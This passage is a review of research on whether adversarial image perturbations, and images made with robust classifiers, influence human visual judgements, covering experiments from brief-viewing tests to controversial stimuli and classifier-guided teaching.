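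Thirty-eight people took part. In each session they sorted pictures into two classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. A participant looked at a cross in the middle of the screen, then saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten high-contrast random patterns followed, for 20 milliseconds each, and the participant pressed one of two buttons. Because the exposure was so short, people made mistakes even on clean pictures, so a perturbation could affect their choices.

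Some pictures were clean, and others had a perturbation aimed at the opposite class, such as a cat altered towards "dog". For a third set, the team turned the same kind of perturbation upside down before adding it. This control kept the perturbation's size and texture but broke its alignment with the picture, and it changed the held-back networks' answers on at most 1.5% of images.

Most people did worse on the perturbed pictures:

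| Task | People tested | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than on flipped controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Across the three tasks, the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than for the flipped controls (95% confidence interval). This interval comes from a 2023 paper by Veerabadran and colleagues, whose Experiment 1 reports the same data from the same 38 people. The two papers therefore provide one result with brief viewing, not an experiment and its replication.

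### Steering or damage

A higher error rate doesn't prove that anyone saw a dog in a picture of a cat. The perturbation may have covered the parts that matter most for recognising the cat, such as the edges of its ears, while the flipped version missed them. With only two buttons, a person who could no longer make out the animal would often press "dog" by chance.

Elsayed and colleagues dealt with this by including pictures for which both answers were wrong. A participant in a cat-and-dog session might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards either "cat" or "dog" with a slightly larger budget of ε = 40. Accuracy on these pictures was always zero, so damage to the picture couldn't lower it. The team instead counted how often people chose the class the perturbation targeted.

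Damage alone can't raise that number above one half. Suppose a participant who sees nothing useful presses "dog" with probability $q$, perhaps because they like dogs. Half the pictures aim at "dog" and half at "cat", so the participant matches the target with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for any value of $q$. A higher rate means that the direction of the perturbation reached the person's decision.

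The rate was significantly above one half in all three tasks. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. It was significant among people's quicker answers but not their slowest ones. The team suggested that successful perturbations made people more confident and therefore faster, but did not ask participants how confident they were.

The team noticed by eye that some perturbations broke up the outlines of objects, while others strengthened edges or changed textures. Some made use of dark areas, where a small change in pixel values is easier to see. The team did not run controlled tests of which features had influenced people's judgements.

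Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, accept that the effect is statistically real but stress that it is small. People's accuracy fell by less than 10% when perturbed pictures replaced normal ones, whereas the ten networks misclassified every perturbed picture.

### What a longer look changes

Elsayed and colleagues had little direct evidence that their perturbations generally fail when people have unlimited time. In an email survey, 13 participants looked again at one image, a spider that people often mistook for a snake when it was shown briefly. Otherwise, the team invited readers to judge the published examples for themselves.

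They offered two explanations, both based on feedback. Signals from the eye first pass forward through the visual areas of the brain, much as information passes through a classifier. Later areas then send signals back to earlier ones, and neighbouring neurons within an area influence each other. A very brief picture followed by masks leaves little time for either process, so the brain may behave more like a feedforward network.

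Feedback may make people robust by letting the brain check its first guess against the picture and discard the guess if it doesn't fit. Engineers would then have a good reason to build feedback connections into their models. Alternatively, people may still be highly vulnerable, but not to attacks computed on feedforward networks. A better surrogate model might then find images that fool people even when they can look for as long as they like.

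The 2018 experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because it varied viewing time, not the feedback itself. More time also lets a person gather more evidence about the real object, which would help even without feedback.

In a later control experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people recruited online the cat-and-dog task with no time limit. Participants made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the flipped controls. This 4.6-point gap is within the range measured with brief viewing, so extra time may have reduced total errors more than it reduced errors caused by the perturbation. The team interprets the gap as a sign that the large perturbations partly hid the animals, and acknowledges that this could also explain some of the original effect.

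Large perturbations can make a picture harder to recognise even when the viewer has unlimited time. In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues let people name handwritten digits freely, with no time limit and no list of options. They tested two attacks, each on a separate group of 300 people. Under a targeted attack that altered a few selected pixels, accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 96.8% on untouched digits. An untargeted one-step attack, which was not designed to produce any particular wrong answer, lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.7%, but it changed the pictures over five times as much in total, moving pixel values by up to about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger drop under the untargeted attack is what one would expect if people's errors came mostly from damage to the image. The accuracy figures don't show whether people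 made the same mistakes as the network.

### Two copies of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues used their paired photographs to measure the effect of much fainter perturbations without rushing participants. They asked which of two altered copies of a photograph looked more like, say, a cat. The photograph's obvious content is the same in both copies, so it can't guide the choice.

The pair stayed on the screen until the participant chose. The perturbation budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels out of 255, and the perturbations came from six networks. The team optimised the perturbations to survive rotation, resizing and shifting, because it couldn't control the screens or seating of participants at home.

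Each of the three experiments used a different kind of pair. The bias in the table is how far above 50% the rate of choosing the predicted picture was, in percentage points, averaged over the four budgets.

| The two copies | Participants | Bias (95% interval) | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like to the networks, and the same cat made less so (Experiment 2) | 389 | 3 to 5 points | One copy may just look sharper |
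| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right (Experiment 3) | 396 | 5 to 7 points | One copy may look more distorted |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" (Experiment 4) | 389 | 5 to 7 points | The question is odd, and people may interpret it differently |

Experiment 4 gives the most convincing evidence about the direction of the effect. Participants judged the same pairs of pictures with one target in some blocks of trials and the other target in the rest. Anyone who always picked the sharper or stranger copy would have picked the same one for both targets and been right half the time. Instead, participants' choices changed with the target they were asked about. On the doubt about Experiment 3, a separate check confirmed that the unmirrored copies looked more distorted, but found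 that people didn't base their choices on this.

The bias grew with the perturbation budget and persisted at the smallest one. When no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels, people in Experiment 4 chose the predicted copy 52% of the time, while a network that wasn't used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

This fits the participants' impression that they were choosing arbitrarily. Elsayed and Mozer relate it to a long line of research in which people's choices reflect signals too weak for them to feel confident about or even notice. The bias is also too small to detect in a single participant and shows only in the average of hundreds of people. Each person made 96 choices that counted, or about 24 per budget if the budgets were evenly spread, far short of the roughly 2,500 needed to tell a 52% preference from chance.

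The team also found no sign that a few unusual pictures produced the whole effect. People rarely misnamed a single altered picture even at ε = 16, so the perturbations hadn't turned the photographs into pictures of something else. The networks were poor at predicting which pictures would work best on people. The rank correlation between people's bias on a picture and that of a held-back network was between 0.13 and 0.29, where 1 would mean that both put the pictures in the same order.

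Participants had unlimited time and the perturbations still influenced them, so feedback evidently doesn't remove every trace of a perturbation. It may only help the real object outweigh the perturbation when that object is relevant to the question.

### Which networks predict people best

If human vision and classifiers respond to some of the same patterns, the type of network might affect how much its perturbations influence people. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a self-attention network. Convolutional networks apply small filters across the picture and combine the results in stages, a design loosely inspired by the visual cortex. Self-attention networks divide the picture into patches and share information between all of them, which is much less like the brain's wiring. The two models were trained on the same data and were almost equally accurate on ImageNet,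 at 86.3% and 86.6%.

Perturbations from both types of model biased people's choices, to 51.5% for the convolutional model and 52.5% for the self-attention model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The team then compared the models directly by using each to alter a copy of the same photograph towards the same class at ε = 16. The 396 people asked which copy looked more like that class favoured the self-attention version by 10 to 13 points.

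The most likely reason is that the self-attention model relied somewhat more on shape than the other model did (46.9% against 41.7% in a test that sets an object's shape against its surface texture). Its perturbations also contained more edges, often along the outlines of the object in the photograph, and people tended to prefer the copy with stronger edges. The correlation was only 0.16, so edges explain a small part of individual choices. People may also have simply picked the copy with more visible structure, which would have produced the same preference. Experiment 4 guarded against this by changing the question, which should reverse the answer, but that check wasn't possible here because both copies were perturbed towards the same class.

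In 2018 the team compared a few versions of one cat picture by eye and suspected that the simulated retina was important for affecting people's perception. In later experiments they couldn't detect a reliably strong benefit from it. Together with the success of both network types, this suggests that the overlap comes from statistical patterns in photographs that both people and networks have learned, rather than from networks closely copying human anatomy.

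### Guessing what the machine thought

A separate dispute concerns "fooling images", which contain no real object. Researchers can evolve abstract patterns until a classifier labels them with great confidence, for example labelling a golden blob a "bagel" or coloured static a "robin". Anh Nguyen and colleagues, who made many of the best-known fooling images, described some as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

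Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested that description. They told most of their participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to work out what it had said. Besides fooling images, they used altered digits, photographs with a small disruptive patch in one corner, and rendered 3D objects with adversarial textures. They mostly reported the share of people who matched the machine more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues went back to the same data and calculated how often the average person matched it:

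| Pictures and answer options | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fooling images: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Same images: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Same images: 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Same images: 48 labels, asked "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| 8 static-like images to match with labels | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
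| Altered digits: 9 remaining digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch: two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D objects: two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The rows with 48 labels show how far apart the two measures can be. A participant who matched the machine on 2 pictures out of 48 counted as above chance, and so did half of those who matched it on exactly one. Under that rule, even blindfolded participants would score

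$$P(k \ge 2) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(k = 1) \approx 0.26 + 0.19 = 0.45, \qquad k \sim \text{Binomial}\big(48, \tfrac{1}{48}\big)$$

The reported 88% is well above 45%, so the agreement is real. But none of the 335 people in those two experiments matched the machine on at least half of the pictures. On average, the machine's label was the ninth or tenth most popular choice. A few pictures accounted for much of the agreement, including one labelled "chain-link fence" that does look like a chain-link fence.

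*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post that also used the open data, found a more specific problem with the digits. When asked which wrong digit the machine had output, people mostly answered "8" whatever the picture was. The post also applied a stricter standard, counting only people whose own results were statistically distinguishable from guessing. For the static-like images, this lowered the share who qualified from 81% to 8.4%. That drop is partly an artefact, since each person gave just eight answers and would have needed at least five matches to qualify.

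Dujmović and colleagues then ran five new experiments, most of them with 200 people. In the first, they took ten of the fooling images and replaced the random wrong labels with ones that shared an obvious feature with the picture. For example, the classifier labelled an image with a glowing orange curve "volcano", so the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Participants agreed with the classifier 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random and 25% expected from guessing.

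The choice of image mattered just as much. The team asked 100 people which of several fooling images for a class looked most and least like that class. A second group chose the network's label well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, though the network was equally confident about both. When the team generated its own static-like images for two networks, agreement was at chance, and no single image did better. Picking images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way did not help either. When the answer choices included tempting alternatives, people chose the networks' label less often than chance.

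Firestone reviewed Dujmović and colleagues' paper, and the journal published his signed review and their reply alongside it. His main complaint was that they had refuted a claim he hadn't made. He and Zhou had set out to show that the pictures weren't *totally* unrecognisable, and above-chance agreement is enough to show that. He added that Nguyen had since conceded that the phrase might have been an overstatement. He also objected that the experimenters had picked rival labels by eye to fit the images, so it was unsurprising that other people agreed with them. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the original paper had gone further, using phrases such as "surprisingly universal agreement" and taking the results as evidence that people and networks share core visual features.

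Both sides have a point because their experiments test different things. Random alternatives test whether a picture has anything in common with the machine's label, while tempting alternatives test whether it has enough to single that label out, which is what the network does when it chooses among 1,000 classes. The fooling images often pass the first test but mostly fail the second, which is harder. Firestone accepted that participants really did perform at chance in the experiment with newly generated static, though he suspected that the limits of human eyesight explained this. Both sides agree that participants were making educated guesses from features such as colour.

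Even perfect guessing would not mean that the pictures had fooled anyone, because a person can explain why a machine might call a golden blob a bagel without taking it for one. Zhou and Firestone make a similar distinction, noting that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. Neither a classifier nor a person who has to pick a label from a list can express that difference. Asking "What is this?" brings the task closer to ordinary seeing, but people still had to choose one of the 48 labels. Borji added a "Cannot tell" button to a similar test because a lucky guess is otherwise indistinguishable from recognition.

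The same caution applies, though less strongly, to the paired photographs. Participants judged for themselves which copy looked more like a cat, but they knew that the team would compare their answers with a machine's. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could make sense of perturbations spread thinly over a whole photograph, but the paired experiments have since shown that this was too pessimistic.

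### How much the bias amounts to

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the paired experiments since 2023, or a failed attempt at one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, fixed picture credits and missing references. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, gave 60 people an untimed forced choice, but used generated images on which robust classifiers disagree, so they didn't test this effect. The evidence for the effect therefore comes from two papers by overlapping teams. But all three paired experiments, which used separate control conditions and more than 1,100 participants in total, found a bias in the predicted direction.

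The results support a real but small effect on people who must pick one of two answers, in a direction the attacker chooses. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that even a weak effect on each person could be reliable across a large population. How much it would matter depends on how undecided people already are. In a simple model of such choices, the viewer adds up the evidence for each option, with some random noise, and picks the one with more. The chance of picking an option is then $\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s$ is the strength of the evidence for that option over the other, relative to the noise. A rate of 52% corresponds to $s$ = 0.05, while the held-back network's 85.3% corresponds to $s$ = 1.05, about 20 times as much. For someone with no other preference, a shift of 0.05 changes 2 choices in 100. For someone who would otherwise answer correctly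 98% of the time, the same shift toward the wrong answer lowers that to 97.7%.

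## What perturbations from robust classifiers do to human judgements

Elsayed, Veerabadran and their colleagues computed their perturbations on standard classifiers, and people's answers shifted only slightly. But perturbations computed on robust classifiers, which are trained on images altered to fool them, can make most people report a different animal from the one in the original photograph.

### Why the changes become visible

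Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, explained the difference with a toy problem. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1, and two kinds of evidence about it:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } 0.95 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

The first number usually equals the label. Each of the other $d$ numbers is almost useless on its own, because it is the label multiplied by a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

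Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and η is 0.03. Averaging the weak numbers reduces the noise to 0.01, so the average lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. Ordinary training favours a classifier that uses only this average, because it is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only $x_1$. But an attacker who moves every weak number by 0.06 shifts the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. Adversarial training therefore pushes the classifier to use $x_1$ instead. It is then right only 95% of the time, but the attacker has to move $x_1$ by more than 1 to change the answer, about 17 times as far as each weak number had to move.

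If $x_1$ stands for an obvious feature, such as pointed ears, and the weak numbers stand for faint texture, the toy problem shows why the two kinds of attack look so different. An attack on the standard classifier alters thousands of faint details without changing the ears, while an attack on the robust classifier has to change them.

Real networks behave in much the same way. Tsipras and colleagues plotted which pixels most affected each network's loss. For standard networks the plots looked like noise, and for robust networks they followed edges and other visible features. The team then attacked the networks with budgets far beyond those in training, such as an ℓ2 length of 40 for ImageNet photographs when training had used 1. The standard networks yielded noisy copies of the original picture, while the robust ones yielded pictures that often resembled another class. (The team concedes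 in an appendix that changes this large can truly change what a picture shows.)

It isn't obvious why this should happen, because robust training penalises sensitivity equally in every direction and contains no information about human eyesight. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation based on how photographs vary. Photographs vary in only a small share of the directions in which pixel values could vary. A network has to respond to some of that variation to tell classes apart, but it can stop responding to all the other directions without losing accuracy. They proved a version of this for very small random noise. If the directions in which photographs don't vary account for a fraction ρ of the network's squared response to the noise, the same fraction of the gradient's squared length lies in those directions. As robust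 training reduces ρ, a larger share of the gradient's squared length has to lie in directions that could turn one plausible photograph into another.

They hypothesise that these are also the changes people notice, but they did not test this with people. They scored gradients by their likeness to those of image-generating models, and found that the likeness falls again when a classifier is too robust. A standard classifier's gradients need not be meaningful. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses a robust classifier to guide image generation, cites a 2021 demonstration that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy.

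### Nine animals and a fifth of a second

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, pointed out that claims about robust networks and human vision rested mainly on visualisations, and that there had been no in-depth study. Gaziv and colleagues ran one in 2023.

The participants were 119 people recruited online. On each trial, a picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen and then nine buttons in random positions, labelled dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. No masking pattern followed the picture, and people could take as long as they liked to answer. The perturbations came from four versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in their training. One had standard training, and the other three were trained on attacks with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

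The team made two kinds of altered picture. The first kind only had to move the classifier away from the right answer. For the second kind, the team altered each photograph eight times, once towards each of the wrong categories. With the classifier trained at a budget of 3 and a perturbation of length 30, which averages about 20 grey levels per value, about 90% of answers to the first kind of picture no longer named the original animal. With the same settings, people shown the second kind chose the intended animal 60% of the time, while random guessing would give about 11%.

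Perturbations of the same length from the standard classifier hardly disrupted people's answers and did not steer them towards the target. This is consistent with the small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues measured, because a task in which people name a clearly visible animal would miss a bias of two or three percentage points.

As in the aeroplane test by Elsayed and colleagues, damage to the picture can't explain the result. If the perturbation only damaged the photograph, people's answers wouldn't depend on the target, so they would match it at most one time in eight (12.5%) on average across the eight targets. Most of the effect must therefore come from the direction of the perturbation. The correction for inattention can't explain the result either. The team used trials with a plain blue circle or triangle to estimate how often each participant pressed a button at random, then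 adjusted the results. The average estimate was 4.9%, and at that rate a corrected 60% corresponds to 57.6% of actual answers.

How strongly the perturbations steered people depended on the classifier's robust training budget. With a budget of 3, people chose the target more than 10% of the time once the perturbation reached a length of about 9. With a budget of 10, the perturbation had to reach a length of about 11. Perturbations from the classifier trained at 1 steered people much less. This agrees with the prediction of Srinivas and colleagues that gradients are most meaningful at an intermediate level of robustness, though three training levels give only a rough idea of which level is best.

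The method also worked on pictures unlike those in the classifier's training set:

| Starting image | How often people chose the target |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 60% |
| Pictures of the same nine animals from other sources | 51% |
| Arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

The figure for noise is the highest of the four but the least impressive. Noise contains no original animal that participants could choose instead of the added one, so a vague resemblance to a frog is enough to make "frog" the best of nine poor answers. For some targets, the images made from noise were often unconvincing.

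Gaziv and colleagues also targeted animals for which the classifier had no label in this task. They averaged the network's internal features over 60 photographs of, say, koalas or octopuses, then altered other pictures until their features approached that average. These changes also steered people's answers, though less strongly on average. In another test, they altered a single picture towards two categories at once, such as frog and bird, and people's answers were often split between the two. The small perturbation budget left little room for two separate animals, so the perturbations tended to combine features of both in one form.

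Elsayed and colleagues had needed very brief exposures, but the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports about equal disruption at every viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds, though the team tested only untargeted perturbations this way. People also needed perturbations about twice as large as a second robust network did for the same amount of disruption. That network had the same design as the first but was trained from a different random start. The comparison is fair because the second network, like a person, is a black-box target. The gap between people and standard classifiers is far larger.

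### Deception or redrawing

Gaziv and colleagues describe these small changes as "wormholes" between categories, and warn that malicious actors might use them to disrupt people's perception without their consent. A less alarming description is that the classifier has learned how to make a dog look like a frog with small changes to the image.

The pictures do well on the direction test for an exploit, since people mostly chose the animal the attacker had picked. They do fairly well on the size test, since random noise of the same length does almost no harm. The effect also can't be confined to a few people. Participants chose the target 60% of the time on average. Even if susceptible people chose it every time and everyone else chose it 12.5% of the time, the ceiling for ruined pictures, 54% of participants would have to be susceptible to produce that average.

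The experiment did not include the remaining test, which is whether people would take their answer back after seeing the original. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, would not call such pictures successful attacks, because if people and the classifier agree on the new content, the image is a valid example of another class.

The clearest evidence for redrawing comes from a study with a different aim. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained what was then the most robust classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Under a standard set of attacks limited to ε = 8, it still misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team then labelled those altered pictures themselves, and on average they gave the original label for only about 64% of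 them.

The team classed 727 of the pictures as invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. A picture counted as valid if one person chose the original label with high confidence, or if any two of the four raters (three people and GPT-4) chose it. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier. The team calls these pictures "deceptive", which is an odd term because the team also says that they clearly depict the wrong object. In the other invalid pictures, people couldn't make out any clear object.

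The scaling trends in the same study point in the same direction. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on this benchmark would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power. People's average accuracy would be 90.5% if they got all the remaining test pictures right. The closeness of these two figures suggests that the last tenth of the benchmark consists largely of pictures that no longer match their labels. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just three human raters, all of them authors. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar impression from a different defended classifier, where successful attacks at the same budget fairly often changed what people saw as well.

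"Redrawing" seems the better word for most of these pictures. They can still do harm, since any doctored photograph can mislead people about what was in front of the camera. But ordinary editing can do this too, and Golan and colleagues cite work in which people changed a picture's true class by hand while staying within a fixed limit on pixel changes. The robust classifier automatically finds a small change that works for almost any starting picture and many targets.

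### Changes that a network ignores

A steering experiment tests whether people respond to the changes that a classifier responds to. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) asked whether people also ignore the changes that a network ignores.

Researchers recorded the activity that a photograph produced at one stage of a network. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity, creating an image called a model metamer. Everything the network computes from that stage onwards, including the label, is nearly the same for both images. Groups of about 20 people sorted the images into 16 categories.

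For standard networks, people's accuracy fell almost to chance when the team matched images to the networks' late stages, and many of the images looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues saw something similar in CLIP. Images that matched the caption "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise, and so did images that matched a string of random letters.

In every visual network that Feather and colleagues compared, adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but training on random noise of the same size did not. People still recognised late-stage metamers from robust networks less well than ordinary photographs. Greater robustness also didn't reliably make metamers easier to recognise. Across 25 robust networks, the rank correlation between the two was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. The team also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an older classifier,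 that were about equally robust. One imitated the first stage of the visual cortex. The other reduced aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a system shrinks a picture carelessly, and its metamers were much easier for people to recognise than the first version's.

A robust network can still classify images differently from people. Its classification stays the same under small changes that people ignore, but it may also stay the same under large changes that people would notice, which adversarial training does not directly penalise. A network can therefore be stable under small changes to every photograph of a cat and still classify some patch of coloured noise as a cat.

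Feather and colleagues also tested each network on the metamers made from the others. The metamers that people failed to recognise were mostly those that other networks also failed to recognise. Much of what a network is insensitive to is therefore specific to that network, which gives an attacker targeting people another reason to optimise on several networks at once.

### Images built to divide classifiers

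Golan and colleagues devised a stricter comparison, which needs no assumption about the correct label. They looked for controversial stimuli, images that two classifiers label differently. For classifiers A and B and two classes $y_a$ and $y_b$, the simplest version of their score is

$$c(x) = \min\big\{ P_A(y_a \mid x),\; P_B(y_b \mid x) \big\}$$

The score is high only if A assigns the image to the first class and B assigns it to the second, both with high confidence. At least one must be wrong, and people's answers can show which.

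In one experiment 30 people judged handwritten digits, and in another 60 people judged small colour pictures. They rated how likely each class was to be present, and could rate every class zero, which avoids the main weakness of a forced choice. Images that two standard classifiers disagreed about usually looked meaningless. When one of the two digit classifiers had been trained on ℓ2 attacks, the images showed traces of a digit, which tended to be the one that the robust classifier reported. For the colour pictures, robust classifiers predicted people's ratings better than standard ones did. A hybrid classifier, trained both to label photographs and to model what they look like, did better still. No classifier predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

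In November 2026 Reznik and colleagues applied the idea to full-scale ImageNet classifiers. They chose four highly robust classifiers and, for each pair, searched for images that the two would label differently. The eight possible classes included lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship. To avoid images that looked like noise, the team adjusted the 130 numbers that controlled an image generator, rather than adjusting pixels directly. The generator could produce only pictures containing object-like forms. The search gave 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, with no time limit, by picking one of the two classifiers' labels and saying whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

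| What predicted a person's choice | Images | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Made to divide that classifier from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Made with two of the other classifiers | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | All 1,008 | 67.3% on average |
| One other participant | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |
| Majority of the other nine people who saw the image | Made to divide a given classifier from another | 85.0% to 86.8% |

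People mostly agreed about what these images showed, and the classifiers the images were designed for did no better than chance. This held even when people said they were certain.

However, part of the result follows from the test's design. For every image, one classifier of the pair favoured the first label and the other favoured the second, and people had to choose between those labels. Each answer therefore matched exactly one of the pair, so average agreement across the four classifiers had to be about 50%, however well they matched people in general. Even two classifiers that each agreed with people on 95% of ordinary photographs would score about 50% on images chosen because the classifiers disagree, provided they erred equally often.

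The design allowed for one of the four classifiers to stand out. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. With real people, no classifier came close to that score. This rules out the possibility that any of the four has category boundaries like a person's, but it doesn't show how much their boundaries differ from a person's.

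The 17 classifiers not used to make the images give a better measure of the gap between classifiers and people. They predicted a person's choice 14 percentage points less often than another person did. The gap would presumably be smaller on everyday photographs, since these images were unusual ones selected because robust classifiers disagreed about them. Among the 17, the more robust classifiers did not agree better with people.

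Reznik's results are hard to compare directly with the steering experiments because all four classifiers that generated Reznik's images were trained on ℓ∞ attacks, with a budget of ε = 4. Gaziv and colleagues got their strong results from classifiers trained on ℓ2 attacks, and found that classifiers trained on ℓ∞ attacks steered people significantly less. Repeating the 2026 study with ℓ2-trained classifiers might show better agreement.

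### How images can steer people across different boundaries

A classifier can steer people's judgements 60% of the time even if it predicts those judgements no better than chance, because steering requires much less than agreement about categories. A change that raises the classifier's confidence in "frog" only has to make the picture look somewhat more like a frog to people.

A simple approximation makes this clearer. Suppose that a viewer's evidence for "frog" would rise at a rate $g$ if the picture changed in the direction best suited to that viewer. The attacker doesn't know this direction, and moves the picture a distance ε in the direction best suited to the classifier. If the angle between the two directions is θ, the viewer's evidence rises by

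$$\Delta_{\text{viewer}} \approx \varepsilon \, g \cos\theta$$

With a standard classifier, the direction that most changes the classifier's output is almost at right angles to the one that most changes a person's judgement, so the perturbation has very little effect on people. If robust training raises the cosine of the angle between them to 0.5, the perturbation has half the effect of a perfectly aligned one of the same size, and doubling it makes up the difference. Nobody has measured this angle for a person. People have been found to need about twice the perturbation that a second network needs, which would fit a cosine of about 0.5 but would fit equally well if people were less sensitive.

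An attacker can overshoot the classifier's boundary without knowing where the human one lies. Gaziv and colleagues used perturbations ten times as large as those their best classifier had trained on. These could move a picture well past the point where the classifier changed its answer, and the point where people changed theirs was often somewhere beyond that.

Controversial stimuli exploit the part of the classifier's direction that people don't share. At a cosine of 0.5 between the classifier's direction and the human one, that part makes up three quarters of the gradient's squared length. A search for images that two classifiers label differently can keep changing an image along that part until one classifier labels it a lion with high confidence, even though no person sees one. Reznik and colleagues add that robust training only constrains a classifier near real photographs, and their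 search didn't have to stay near one.

Together, the two sets of results mean that an attacker could use a robust classifier to work out how to change a picture, but could not rely on it to tell whether the change had worked. The classifier's confidence that a particular image shows a frog is a poor predictor of whether people will agree, so an attacker who needed a reliable effect would still have to test the images on people and discard the failures.

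### Using the method to teach

The same calculation can strengthen the correct answer instead of replacing it. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), including Gaziv and DiCarlo, altered pictures to raise a robust classifier's score for the true class and tested whether this helped people recognise them. Participants saw each animal picture for 17 milliseconds and sorted it into one of 16 types. They were right 75% of the time on the original photographs and up to 84% on the altered ones, with a perturbation of ℓ2 length 20. Three standard tools for improving contrast and lighting, including the automatic setting in Adobe's Lightroom, changed the pixels more but had no significant effect on accuracy.

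The team then taught people unfamiliar categories: four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and two kinds of colon tissue. Learners judged 128 training pictures and found out after each one whether they were right. Some learners started with pictures that the classifier rated as easy, perturbed to strengthen their distinguishing features. The perturbation began at a length of 8, halved after each block of 16 pictures, and was absent from the last two blocks, while the pictures became harder. Everyone then took the same test on randomly chosen, unaltered pictures, without feedback.

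| Task | Chance | Ordinary training | L-WISE training | Gain in margin above chance | Training time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moths | 25% | 47% | 60% | 58% | 20% |
| Skin lesions | 25% | 38% | 47% | 72% | 23% |
| Colon tissue | 50% | – | – | 33% | 22% |

Strengthening the pictures was enough to produce most of the benefit. When the team strengthened randomly chosen pictures instead of easy ones, test accuracy was 58% for moths and 45% for skin lesions, and the full method was not significantly better. The order of the pictures mattered more than choosing easy ones. When the strengthened pictures appeared in a shuffled order, accuracy was 53% for moths and 39% for skin lesions, and the skin lesion result was no real improvement on ordinary training. Each group had only about 30 to 60 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

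This experiment is good evidence that robust classifiers pick out features that people can use. The enlarged wing spots in one moth, for example, are real marks of the species, and learners could then find them in ordinary photographs. It is also the only experiment of this kind in which the effect of altered pictures carried over to unaltered ones. The learners were paid volunteers who wanted to learn and got correct feedback after every picture, which is very different from influencing someone against their will.

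But the method also teaches people the classifier's mistakes. Strongly altered pictures of harmless moles all tended towards the same smooth, even blob, which hides how varied such moles are. Most of the skin pictures came from people with pale skin, and Talbot and colleagues warn that strengthening "melanoma" in these pictures could teach doctors to expect the way it looks on pale skin and to miss it on darker skin.

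## Images designed to control recorded brain activity

Elsayed, Veerabadran, Gaziv and their colleagues computed their perturbations using networks trained to label photographs, without any brain data. Neuroscientists can build a closer model of the brain, at least for animals, by fitting it to recordings from chosen neurons. They can then design an image to change those neurons' firing in a particular way and use electrodes to check whether it did.

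### Fitting a model to a neuron

An encoding model usually starts from an image-recognition network that somebody has already trained. If $\varphi(x)$ is the list of numbers that one layer of the network produces for image $x$, the predicted response of a neuron is

$$\hat r(x) = w \cdot \varphi(x) + b$$

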